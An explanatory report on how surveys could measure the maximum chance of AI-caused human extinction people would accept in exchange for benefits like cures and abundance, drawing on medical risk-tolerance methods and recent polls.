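# Survey experiments trading AI extinction risk against promised benefits such as cures and abundance

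## Background: a chance of extinction and a benefit in one question

Some surveys about artificial intelligence ask in a single question whether a promised benefit is worth a stated chance of human extinction. Adam Kruger, a recruiter at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, built one version as a side project. His website presents a hypothetical global vote on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In the scenario, experts know how to build it and are confident about the possible outcomes. There is a 90% chance of utopia, in which all disease ends, people live as long as they want, and each person is wealthier than the richest person is today. There is a 10% chance that every human dies. The experts will build it only if a majority of voters agrees.

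In a *paired question*, respondents make a single judgment about a risk of catastrophe and a benefit together. Most AI polls cover only the risk or only the benefit, or mention both without specifying how large either is.

Visitors to the site can vote, explain their reasons and read other people's. The count does not measure public opinion, however many people vote, because visitors to a website about superintelligence are not a representative sample of the public. Self-selected groups can have very unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band before the event. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection probably explains a good part of that gap, though the wording also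 differed a little and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys.

### What the question is made of

In the question, imaginary experts have set the chance of extinction at 10% and only two outcomes are possible, so voters do not have to work out how dangerous superintelligence would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists real estimates from 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist) down to less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own figure is 10–20%, has called all such numbers wild guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Fixing the odds lets people who disagree as much as Yampolskiy and LeCun consider the same gamble. But respondents may not accept those odds. Someone who privately puts the danger at 50%, and votes no for that reason, gives the same answer as someone who accepts the 10%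 and finds it too high.

The benefit weighed against the risk combines health, long life and wealth, so a yes vote doesn't show which of these persuaded the voter. To separate their effects, researchers need a *survey experiment*, which randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question so that differences in the answers come from the wording. If half the sample is offered cures alone and the other half is offered cures plus great wealth, the difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of adding wealth. *Scope sensitivity* is how much answers change with the size of the benefit or harm.

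Under Kruger's terms, everyone shares both the benefits and the risk, so most questions of fairness don't arise. Another survey could give the cures only to rich countries, or only to people born fifty years from now. Kruger's wording does, however, leave out future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, although in practice either everyone would die or no one would. On a *person-affecting view*, which holds that an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, those deaths are roughly the whole loss. People who also count the generations that would never be born will think the loss is far larger.

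People who vote yes accept a one-in-ten chance of death for themselves and also impose it on everyone who votes no. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, argued that nobody should decide which risks are acceptable without considering the views of all the people who may be exposed (Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*). A world referendum is one of the most direct ways to consult them, but the losing side could still be exposed to a risk it voted against.

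The vaguest element is what happens if the vote fails. Without a majority there is no superintelligence, but voters do not learn how long that would last. They have to guess whether a second vote could follow after twenty years of safety research, and whether ordinary medicine would eventually find most of the cures anyway. Some may take "no" to mean waiting for utopia and others to mean giving it up for good, and a pollster who does not spell out the alternative cannot know which meaning a voter had in mind.

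### Believed risk, acceptable risk and policy

People discussing polls often confuse how likely respondents think extinction is, how much risk they would accept, and what they want companies or governments to do. In an invented example, Ana thinks there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, and would accept no more than 1% even for an end to all disease. Ben thinks the chance is 15% and would accept up to 25% for the same benefit. Ana wants AI development stopped and Ben does not, although he thinks extinction is much more likely, because only Ana thinks the risk is higher than she would accept. The 1% and the 25% are their *maximum acceptable risks*, the highest probability of extinction each would accept in return for that benefit.

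The level of risk people would accept doesn't determine which policy they support, either. Carla agrees with Ben on both numbers but also believes that a ten-year pause would cut the danger from 15% to 5%. She would take the gamble if it were now or never, but she supports the pause because the gamble can wait.

Kruger's question is meant to hold the believed risk fixed, so it bears on acceptable risk. A voter who says yes has a maximum acceptable risk of at least 10% for that bundle of benefits, given whatever the voter imagines would happen otherwise. A voter who says no may have a maximum below 10%, such as 9% or one in a million, or may have no maximum in mind at all. Some people treat the survival of humanity as a *protected value*, which they say must not be traded for any amount of other goods. Others give a *protest response*, rejecting the question or its premises, perhaps because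 they do not believe that experts could ever know such odds. A simple tally does not distinguish between these kinds of no. Every answer is also a *stated preference*, inferred from what people say they would choose, because nobody can observe a real worldwide vote on this question.

The usual questionnaire doesn't cover acceptable risk. In the one printed in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a 0 to 100% slider to rate the likelihood that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two, and another slider to rate the impact of extinction on society, from negligible to catastrophic. They then chose a policy: speed AI up, keep the current pace, slow down, or pause indefinitely. A researcher can use these answers to check whether people who expect extinction also tend to want a pause, but not to find out how much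 risk respondents would accept, or in return for what.

People's worries about AI are a poor guide to their politics. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI-caused extinction likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Neither result comes from a question that paired a chance of extinction with a benefit.

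### Why a question about risk alone cannot settle it

Researchers on risk were arguing about this long before anyone polled on superintelligence. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, wrote a guide to such decisions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1994 Fischhoff argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, give a compact formula for the reason:

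RT(X) = PB(X) − b × PR(X)

Here RT is a person's readiness to take the risky option X, PB is the benefit the person sees in it, PR is the risk the person sees in it, and b is how heavily that person weighs risk against benefit. A poll that covers only the danger measures PR but not PB or b, so it cannot show whether the right-hand side is above or below zero, or whether a larger benefit would raise it above zero.

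Their own survey, which repeated a study from 1978, measured benefit and risk separately. One group of participants rated the benefits of thirty activities and technologies and was told to ignore the risks. Another group rated the risk of dying from each and was told to ignore the benefits. Everyone then judged whether the present level of risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity or technology would have to become. Motor vehicles and motorcycles scored almost the same on risk, at 50 and 48, but 60 and 27 on benefit. They look nearly equal on the risk ratings alone, but in the formula motor vehicles come out ahead for any value of b below about 16. The survey didn't ask about extinction, and simply subtracting risk from benefit may well not work there, because a protected value behaves like a b so large that no benefit can make up for the risk. Even so,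 a poll about extinction that asks only about risk leaves out the benefits in the same way.

The personal essay *Mourning a life without AI* shows how a large enough possible benefit can make someone hopeful about AI despite a high risk of extinction. Its author thinks advanced AI will more likely than not kill every human within twenty years. A poll question about danger alone would place this person among the most alarmed people in the country. But the author also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, and concludes that, in expectation, life will be much better than it would have been without recent AI progress. This is a forecast about the author's own prospects, and it doesn't imply consent to the risk or support for a policy of building superintelligence.

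A few polls come closer to pairing extinction risk with a benefit. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a *Politico* poll in which 48% preferred to pause development to reduce risks and 31% preferred to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The poll gave no probability and named no particular benefit, so respondents had to guess at both. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey asked whether creating AI would be wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", again with no stated risk. The German survey behind *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collected separate ratings of risk, benefit and overall value for many possible outcomes, including that AI "destroys humanity". But a rating of that outcome's benefit doesn't measure the benefit of a technology that might lead to it,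 which is what would be traded against a chance of extinction. No published study on AI appears to have randomly varied both the chance of extinction and the benefit on offer.

### Extinction, lesser catastrophes and loss of control

Paired questions also depend on what the bad outcome is, which is loosely defined in public discussion of AI. AI researchers use the shorthand "p(doom)" for a best guess at the probability of disaster. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

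Catastrophe, extinction and *disempowerment* (permanent loss of control) are very different risks. A catastrophe that kills a billion people leaves seven billion who might rebuild, while extinction leaves nobody. Under disempowerment, everyone could go on living, possibly in good health and great comfort, but with no say over their future. Someone might accept a 10% chance of disempowerment in return for an end to disease and still refuse a 10% chance of extinction for the same benefit.

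The best-known survey of AI researchers combines two of these outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), participants estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question added a limit of 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the average answer to that version as a 14.4% "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment. How the researchers would have divided the figure between the two outcomes is unknown, so a survey writer who presents 14% as the expert estimate of everyone dying overstates what the experts said. Kruger's wording is unambiguous because it specifies that every human being dies. The real-world estimates listed beneath it on the site cover a mix of outcomes, with figures for "catastrophic outcomes" next to Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI wipes humanity out.

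### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a level of risk that until recently could have seemed purely hypothetical, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their colleague Samuel Marks gave no figure and spoke of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently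 without better alignment, but said only that most people could die in that case.

Hubinger's and Kruger's similar numbers measure different risks. The 10% in Kruger's global vote is the chance of extinction if the experts build superintelligence. Hubinger's number is the chance of extinction over a decade, whether or not anyone builds it. If only superintelligence could cause extinction, and it had a 50% chance of arriving in that decade, a 10% risk over the decade would mean a 20% risk if it arrived.

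Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and some readers took the warnings for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. The leading companies still promise cures and abundance, which roughly correspond to the other 90% of the vote. Axios compared the situation to a Boeing safety chief announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and said almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely right for the plane, because passengers gain only a trip and have other ways to travel. It is less clearly right for drugs, because people who are ill enough do accept treatments that carry a serious chance of killing them, for the benefit they might bring.

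## How the highest acceptable risk is measured

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how high a risk of death patients would accept, and most of their methods could be used in a survey about extinction. Four would suit a question like Kruger's: a yes/no vote at a fixed risk, a threshold question, the standard gamble and the discrete choice experiment. They differ mainly in whether people state their own limit or a statistician works it out from their choices.

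### Votes and thresholds

Kruger's global vote is a yes/no question at a single level of risk. To measure how support changes with risk, a researcher would randomly show each respondent one of several levels, say 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%, and keep the rest of the wording the same. In an invented example, 45% of people accept a 5% risk and 30% accept a 10% risk. The groups differ only in the risk they were shown, so about 15% of people have a highest acceptable risk between 5% and 10%.

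Asking each person about only one risk level keeps the comparison between levels clean, because nobody can judge one number against another. But each answer shows only whether that person's maximum is above or below that level, so the researcher learns how limits are spread across the population and almost nothing about any one person's limit.

A threshold question measures the highest risk each person will accept. Respondents choose between staying as they are and taking a beneficial but risky option. The survey then raises the risk for those who accept and lowers it for those who refuse. Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Different diseases, different needs* to study gene therapy for rare inherited diseases. In their scoring, someone who accepts the therapy at a 5% chance of severe side effects but refuses it at 10% has a limit between 5% and 10%.

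In *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023) asked 982 British adults to imagine a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years, and offered them a preventive treatment with side effects. People who accepted the highest risk on the list wrote down their own maximum. People who refused the lowest risk were asked whether they would accept any risk at all, which separates those with a very low limit from those who would accept none. A survey about AI ought to copy these follow-up questions.

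Answers to a threshold question can depend on the first risk it offers. A 5% chance of extinction looks low after an opening offer of 10%, but very high after one of 1 in 10,000. Psychologists call this anchoring. Veldwijk and colleagues suspected it in their own results. Their questions about mild side effects started at 5%, and the average limit was 18.1%, far below the 50.8% they got from the same people by another method. In medicine the opening number can come from clinical trials, but superintelligence has had no trials, so any starting point is arbitrary.

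### The standard gamble

Health economists use the standard gamble to put a number on how bad an illness is. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes a version in which a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and taking a gamble with probability *p* of perfect health and 1 − *p* of immediate death. The interviewer looks for the *p* at which the person finds the two options equally good. On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the value of living with the illness is *p*. Someone who would accept up to a 10% chance of death to be rid of an illness values life with it at 0.9.

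Kruger's question has almost exactly this form, with the present world replacing illness, utopia replacing perfect health, and extinction replacing death. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for utopia, a voter whose limit is 10% places the present world at 0.9, and a voter whose limit is 1% places it at 0.99. The answer of anyone who refuses every risk is scored as 1, as if the present, with all its diseases, were already as good as utopia. Hardly any of these voters can believe that. They may dislike gambling, or object to gambling with other people's lives, but the method can't distinguish these reasons from satisfaction with the present.

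People also find the task hard. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* mentions that many patients had trouble understanding an earlier version sent by mail. It also describes two ways of changing the odds, either raising the risk of death gradually or jumping back and forth between high and low values. Labels can also change the answers. In *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios*, parents read identical descriptions of a sick child's condition, randomly labelled "cancer" or "a serious illness", and those who saw the word "cancer" rated the condition as worse. The words "artificial intelligence" could easily affect answers too, and a researcher could test this by offering some respondents the same gamble with an unnamed technology.

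### Working the limit out from choices

In a *discrete choice experiment*, respondents choose repeatedly between whole packages without naming the highest risk they would accept, and the researcher estimates from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Veldwijk and colleagues gave the same 982 people fifteen choices, each offering two treatments or no treatment. The treatments differed in how much they reduced the chance of arthritis, how and how often the patient took them, and the chances of three kinds of side effect.

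Each percentage point off the chance of arthritis was worth an estimated 0.05 on an arbitrary scale of value, and each percentage point of serious infection risk subtracted an estimated 0.14. Cutting the chance of arthritis by 40 points was therefore worth 40 × 0.05 = 2.0. The maximum acceptable risk is the infection risk that would cancel out this benefit, which is 2.0 / 0.14, or roughly 14 percentage points.

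One advantage of this method for AI is that it would give each benefit in Kruger's bundle its own weight. But researchers calculate the maximum acceptable risk without any respondent confirming it. Nobody in the arthritis study saw a treatment with more than a 5% chance of serious infection, so the 14% maximum assumes that the trend continues in a straight line well beyond the data. The 50.8% limit for mild side effects is even less reliable, because the highest chance offered was 10%.

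Choice experiments and threshold questions can give similar average results. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, surveyed 249 people about devices for treating narrowed arteries in the limbs. To lower their chance of needing a repeat procedure, respondents accepted an average increase in five-year mortality of 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 in the threshold questions, from a baseline of 8%. But the two results differed by more than 2 points for almost half of the individuals, so a survey of this kind can describe a population fairly well and still be inaccurate for any one respondent.

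An average can also mislead about how a vote would turn out. If two people would accept no risk of extinction and a third would accept 30%, their mean limit is 10%, yet a proposal with a 1% risk would lose by two votes to one. The median is therefore the number to report for a referendum.

### The formula and what it leaves out

One simple model fits both the vote and the choice experiment:

value of accepting = *a* + *b* × benefit − *c* × risk

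Here "benefit" is 1 if the offer includes the benefit and 0 if it does not, *b* is how much the benefit is worth to people, and *c* is how much each percentage point of extinction risk counts against the offer. The constant *a* is whatever else tips people towards accepting or refusing. A person is on the fence when the total is zero, so:

maximum acceptable risk = (*a* + *b* × benefit) / *c*

In an invented example, ending all disease is worth *b* = 1.2, and each percentage point of risk lowers the offer's value by *c* = 0.3. If *a* is 0, the highest acceptable risk is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 percentage points. If *a* is −0.6, it falls to 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 points. If *a* is −2, the formula gives −0.8 / 0.3, or about −2.7. A probability can't be negative, so this result means that the typical respondent would reject the offer even if it carried no risk.

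Analysts usually turn the value into a predicted share of yes votes with a logistic curve, on which a value of zero corresponds to 50%. *Measuring the harm of sugar sweetened beverages and internalities associated with it* fits an equation of this kind to yes/no answers about paying for a hypothetical pill. With the invented numbers for AI, the curve gives these shares:

| Constant *a* | Maximum acceptable risk | Yes votes at 0% risk | Yes votes at 1% risk | Yes votes at 10% risk |
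|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 77% | 71% | 14% |
| −0.6 | 2% | 65% | 57% | 8% |
| −2 | none | 31% | 25% | 2% |

The constant captures reluctance to gamble at all. Two people may place the same value on the cures and the same weight on the danger, yet one of them may still not want humanity to gamble. Veldwijk and colleagues left the constant out when they calculated acceptable risks, which makes sense for comparing a riskier treatment with a safer one. For a vote on whether to gamble, leaving it out would make the highest acceptable risk 4% in every row of the table.

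Unfortunately, *a* also includes other things. In the arthritis study, a single constant represented everything about having no treatment, including the 60% chance of arthritis. In an AI survey, *a* would include whatever respondents imagine happening after a no vote, which Kruger's wording doesn't specify.

One assumption behind the simple ratio is that each extra point of risk counts the same as the last, as Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) explain in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*. This need not be true, and in one of their made-up examples the first 3 points of a 15-point risk account for more than half of its weight. *Eliciting Benefit–Risk Preferences and Probability-Weighted Utility Using Choice-Format Conjoint Analysis* tested 570 patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, for such uneven weighting, because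 it changes the risk they appear to accept. With extinction, the step from no risk to 1% may well matter far more to people than the step from 10% to 11%. Fitting a straight line would then turn that first jump into a negative *a*, wrongly suggesting that people who would gladly take a safe utopia don't want one.

Another assumption is that only one risk changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in exchange for an end to disease a person would accept at most a 4% chance of extinction, or at most an 8% chance of permanently losing control to AI. The person wouldn't necessarily accept both at once, because either risk alone already offsets the full value of the cures. On a straight-line model, 2% and 4% together would reach the limit. Measuring the two risks separately and adding up the answers therefore counts the benefit twice.

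### What patients accept

*WEIGHING TREATMENT BENEFITS AGAINST TREATMENT RISKS*, a 2006 conference abstract by Johnson, Ozdemir and colleagues, reports a choice experiment with 357 people who had Crohn's disease. One of the side effects was death or disability from PML, a brain infection linked to the drug natalizumab. PML kills about a fifth of the people who get it and leaves 40% of the survivors seriously disabled, according to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*. Patients accepted an average PML risk of 7.2% over ten years to go from severe daily symptoms to remission, and 4.7% if they started from moderate symptoms.

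*Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues, 2007), the journal article that followed, found that patients would accept annual risks of PML, serious infection or lymphoma of 0.69–0.81% for relief from severe symptoms and 0.39–0.55% for relief from moderate ones. These results are consistent with the ten-year figures. Three of the 2006 abstract's eight authors worked for Elan, a company that sold natalizumab, and the abstract states that patients would accept more risk than the drug carried. This is a reason to want independent replication, but not to dismiss the result.

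The closest medical parallel to a gamble on utopia is a survey of patients with multiple sclerosis. *Risk tolerance to MS therapies* (Fox, Salter and colleagues, 2015) asked them about an imaginary treatment that would permanently reverse every symptom but might cause immediate, painless death. The median patient would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, and Kruger's 10% is a thousand times higher. The survey also asked about natalizumab with its real benefits and risks, and between 15% and 23% of respondents would take no risk for their therapy.

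Cleveland Clinic's *A Window into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies* (2019) describes a later, larger survey by the same lead researcher, in which patients were even more cautious. The benefit was smaller, with half as many relapses and a 30% slower build-up of disability. The 3,171 participants started at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and moved up or down from there. For PML, they tolerated a risk of only 1 in 1,000,000.

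The accepted risks range from one in a million to the 13 percentage points that Sutphin and colleagues found for a device that avoids a repeat procedure. Sick people cannot differ that much in how they value their lives, so some of the gap must come from the diseases and the benefits, and some probably comes from the surveys. Fox and colleagues reported a median, whereas Johnson and colleagues reported means, which a few very risk-tolerant patients can raise. Johnson's patients chose between treatments, while Fox's could refuse treatment. Sutphin's respondents already faced an 8% chance of dying, so a few more points may have seemed small to them. No number from this literature should be presented as the risk of extinction that people would accept in exchange for cures.

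Crohn's patients accepted more risk for a bigger improvement. Corazolla and colleagues found that people with worse prospects under existing care tended to accept more risk from gene therapy, although they had only 85 surveys, eight of them from parents of children with the most severe disease. The same pattern might hold for AI. If so, a terminally ill voter and a healthy one will answer Kruger's question differently, and so will people who differ only in how they expect the world to go without superintelligence.

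### From a patient's choice to a vote on everyone

A patient who takes a dangerous drug usually risks only their own life. Some medical surveys ask people to choose for someone else. In *PATIENTS', PARENTS', AND PHYSICIANS' RISK-BENEFIT TRADE-OFF PREFERENCES FOR CROHN'S DISEASE TREATMENTS*, parents chose for their own child, and specialists chose for a young, a middle-aged and an elderly patient. Each choice still affected one patient, who stood to gain from the treatment. A vote for superintelligence would put billions of people at risk, including those who would rather stay as they are.

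Patients also know a good deal about what they are trading. Someone with severe Crohn's disease knows what a bad day is like and may remember remission. Respondents to the AI surveys have to imagine both outcomes, because nobody has lived in a world without disease or seen a species like ours end. Patients may also face the choice in real life. A doctor may offer them the same drug next month, and they can stop taking it if the side effects are mild but unpleasant.

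Even so, patients may not act on the numbers they gave in a survey. Economists call the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do choose *hypothetical bias*. In surveys about money, people often promise to pay more than they do when the payment is real. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason* looked at patients with multiple sclerosis who were actually deciding whether to stay on natalizumab. Their decisions depended less than expected on their objective risk of PML, and more on their own and their neurologists' views and experiences. Researchers can therefore sometimes compare survey answers with behaviour for drugs, but they can't do so for extinction, and they don't know whether those surveys overstate or understate the risk people would accept. People might accept more risk in a survey than in a real referendum, or they might refuse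 on principle in a survey and then waver when a dying relative could be saved.

Answers may depend heavily on whether respondents think they will matter. Someone who believes lawmakers will read the results has a reason to think hard, but if they support a ban, they also have a reason to understate the risk they would accept. Someone who thinks of the survey as a game can use the question to express a mood, such as dislike of technology companies or excitement about the future, without expecting any consequences.

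A May 2026 poll shows how readily people answer this kind of life-and-death question. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), half of the 1,112 American adults surveyed imagined that everyone in the world had to press a red or a blue button in private. If more than half the world pressed blue, everyone would survive. If less than half did, only those who pressed red would survive. The other half of the sample got the same question with purple instead of red and yellow instead of blue. The poll did not mention AI and offered no benefit beyond survival.

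In the red and blue version, 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% were not sure. In the purple and yellow version, 62% chose yellow, 24% chose purple and 14% were not sure. The differences between the versions are within sampling error. In both, a clear majority picked the button that could get them killed over the one that guaranteed their own survival. Respondents risked nothing by choosing it in an online poll, and it is the answer most people would like to be able to give, so the results may not show what they would do if their lives were at stake. Most people may also be that public-spirited, or that confident in everyone else.

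Although the totals were similar, the gap between Harris and Trump voters differed sharply between the two colour schemes. With red and blue buttons, 77% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose the option that could save everyone, against 52% of Trump voters. With purple and yellow buttons, the figures were 70% and 64%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to 6. With only about 200 people in each group, chance could account for part of the change. But red and blue are the colours of the two main American parties, and some respondents may well have chosen a button for its colour. People also associate AI with particular companies, billionaires and politicians, which could distort a paired question in the same way.

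### A sketch of an experiment on AI

An experiment could start from Kruger's wording and randomise four parts of it. The chance of extinction could be 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%. The benefit could be an end to all disease, an end to disease plus lives as long as people want, or both plus great wealth. The recipients could be everyone alive, only people in the countries that build the technology, or only people born fifty years from now. If a majority votes "no", the outcome could be that nobody ever builds superintelligence, that a second vote follows in twenty years at half the risk, or that ordinary medicine finds most of the cures within a century.

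That makes 162 versions. With 3,240 respondents, only 20 people would see each version, but 540 would see each level of risk, enough to estimate the share of yes votes at that level to within about 4 percentage points. Each benefit, group of recipients and alternative would be seen by 1,080 people. Researchers could estimate the average effect of each part well, but they would need far more people to find out whether, for example, great wealth matters only when everyone shares it.

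The version with a 0% risk of extinction would show how many people refuse superintelligence even if it safely brings utopia. Without it, researchers could not tell whether people dislike superintelligence itself or are sharply averse to the first percentage point of risk.

Each respondent would vote once at the assigned risk before seeing any other number. Follow-up questions would then raise or lower the risk to find a personal limit. Because the starting risks would be random, researchers could also measure anchoring. If people who started at 25% ended up with much higher limits than those who started at 1%, the opening number would have strongly influenced the limits. Anyone who refused every risk offered would say whether any risk at all was acceptable and explain why. Everyone would also say whether they had believed the stated odds and whether they thought the results could influence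 policy. If a legislature had agreed to receive the findings, the researchers could tell a random half of the sample and see whether that half answered differently.

A survey on extinction risk would need a picture to explain small probabilities. Interviewers for *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey* showed people a grid of 10,000 human figures to explain changes in risk as small as 1 in 10,000. The same grid would mislead people about extinction, because 1,000 shaded figures would look like a disaster with 9,000 survivors. Each figure would have to be replaced by a square representing a possible future, with nobody left alive in the shaded ones.

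## What people answer when AI's dangers and benefits are weighed together

No pollster, university or research group seems to have published a survey of a representative sample that states both a probability of extinction from AI and a benefit, let alone an experiment that randomises them. Kruger's global vote states both, but its voters are whoever visits the site. The only other polls mention AI's dangers and benefits together without putting numbers on them, so they can't show the maximum risk people would accept. They do suggest that support for caution depends a great deal on what people think they would have to give up for it.

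*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American adults by the polling firm Public First, came fairly close to testing this trade-off, but it asked about the dangers and benefits separately. In the survey, 22% put the chance that a superintelligence drives humans extinct within 100 years above 10%. Respondents also said how fast development should go "given the potential benefits and risks from advanced AI". About a third wanted to keep the current pace, about a third wanted to slow down, and only a small minority wanted to accelerate. Because the question about pace doesn't specify how large the benefits or risks are, someone who chose the current pace could be willing to accept a 20% chance of extinction or could think the chance is zero.

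The same survey shows how badly words like "likely" translate into numbers. Asked to suppose that superintelligence arrives within thirty years, 40% thought it likely that it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, nearly twice the share who put extinction above 10%. The two figures can be consistent, since superintelligence might never arrive, or might try and fail, but some people probably call an event likely and then give it a probability of 5%. Most later polls use words such as "moderate", which could mean a 2% risk to one person and 30% to another. In the poll that Public First ran for *Politico* in September 2026, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune.

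In that poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If a paired question said that experts put the risk at 10%, a good part of that 26% would probably answer with a lower number in mind.

### Which side is bigger

The simplest way to make people weigh AI's risks against its benefits is to ask which are greater. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits, and 34% said the reverse. Two years earlier the split was 52% to 45%. These answers show only whether people put the right-hand side of Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula above or below zero.

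Respondents can also decide for themselves which risks and benefits to consider. The think tank's commentary on the result mentions job losses and deepfakes, and someone who worries only about deepfakes counts the same as someone who expects extinction. The question gives no probability and names no benefit, and respondents can answer that the risks are bigger without agreeing to give anything up.

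Americans gave similar answers in an early 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 57% said the costs of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). In Australia, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) puts the share who think the risks outweigh the benefits at 46%, which is 18 points below the Lowy Institute's figure for the same year. The answer options may explain the gap. The Lowy Institute's two options account for 98% of its respondents, and a questionnaire that also offers "about equal" or "not sure" will draw people away from both sides. A sponsor's interests don't always push the number in the expected direction. Here they are clearer in the campaign's summary, which describes the 46% as "most".

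People set much stricter standards when the question includes no benefits. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Kruger's 10% is three million times higher. That comparison is a bit unfair, because a flight lasts a few hours and superintelligence would be permanent. More importantly, respondents gave up nothing by asking for the safety of an airliner, so the 94% doesn't show how many would vote no if they were also offered a cure for every disease. Noetel (2026), writing about the survey, argued that people will take up AI once it is trustworthy, not because of campaigns about its benefits, and researchers who agree have little reason to include benefits in their questions.

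Some people may oppose AI whatever its benefits. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed with the statement that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. The other 50.5% includes people who took no side as well as those who agreed, so it is only an upper limit on the share who would reject AI no matter what it offered.

### Believing in the cure and the catastrophe

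Many people expect AI to bring both major benefits and disaster. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, run for Yahoo in late October 2025. In the poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help solve big problems such as curing cancer, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Because these shares add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must think both are likely, and the true figure could be as high as 53%.

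Expecting both outcomes is consistent, because AI could cure cancer in 2035 and kill everyone in 2050. Kruger's question allows only two outcomes, which rules out that sequence. Someone who expects the cure first and the disaster later might well struggle with such a question, or might value the benefit less because nobody would enjoy it for long. The Yahoo poll asked what respondents believed. It named a benefit but gave no probabilities, and it didn't ask respondents to accept or refuse anything.

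The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has the most detailed set of ratings. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that proponents argue it would bring enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible dangers as reasons not to.

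Similar shares of respondents endorsed the reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Two-thirds (66%) called abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to develop it, and 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. As reasons in favor, 67% endorsed solving all major scientific challenges and 58% endorsed ending disease, aging and death. At least 32% of respondents must have called abundance a good reason for development and extinction a good reason against it, which they could not have done if asked to choose between the two.

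Only 66% saw extinction as a good reason not to build something, while 23% called it a *bad* reason. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too far-fetched to matter, but a fair number seem to have misread the scale and ticked "bad" because extinction would be bad. Between 22% and 24% gave the same answer about every other danger on the list, including the much milder "transformation of human society and values". If people did misread the scale, the 66% is too low, and the apparent tie between abundance and extinction is partly a result of how the answer options were worded.

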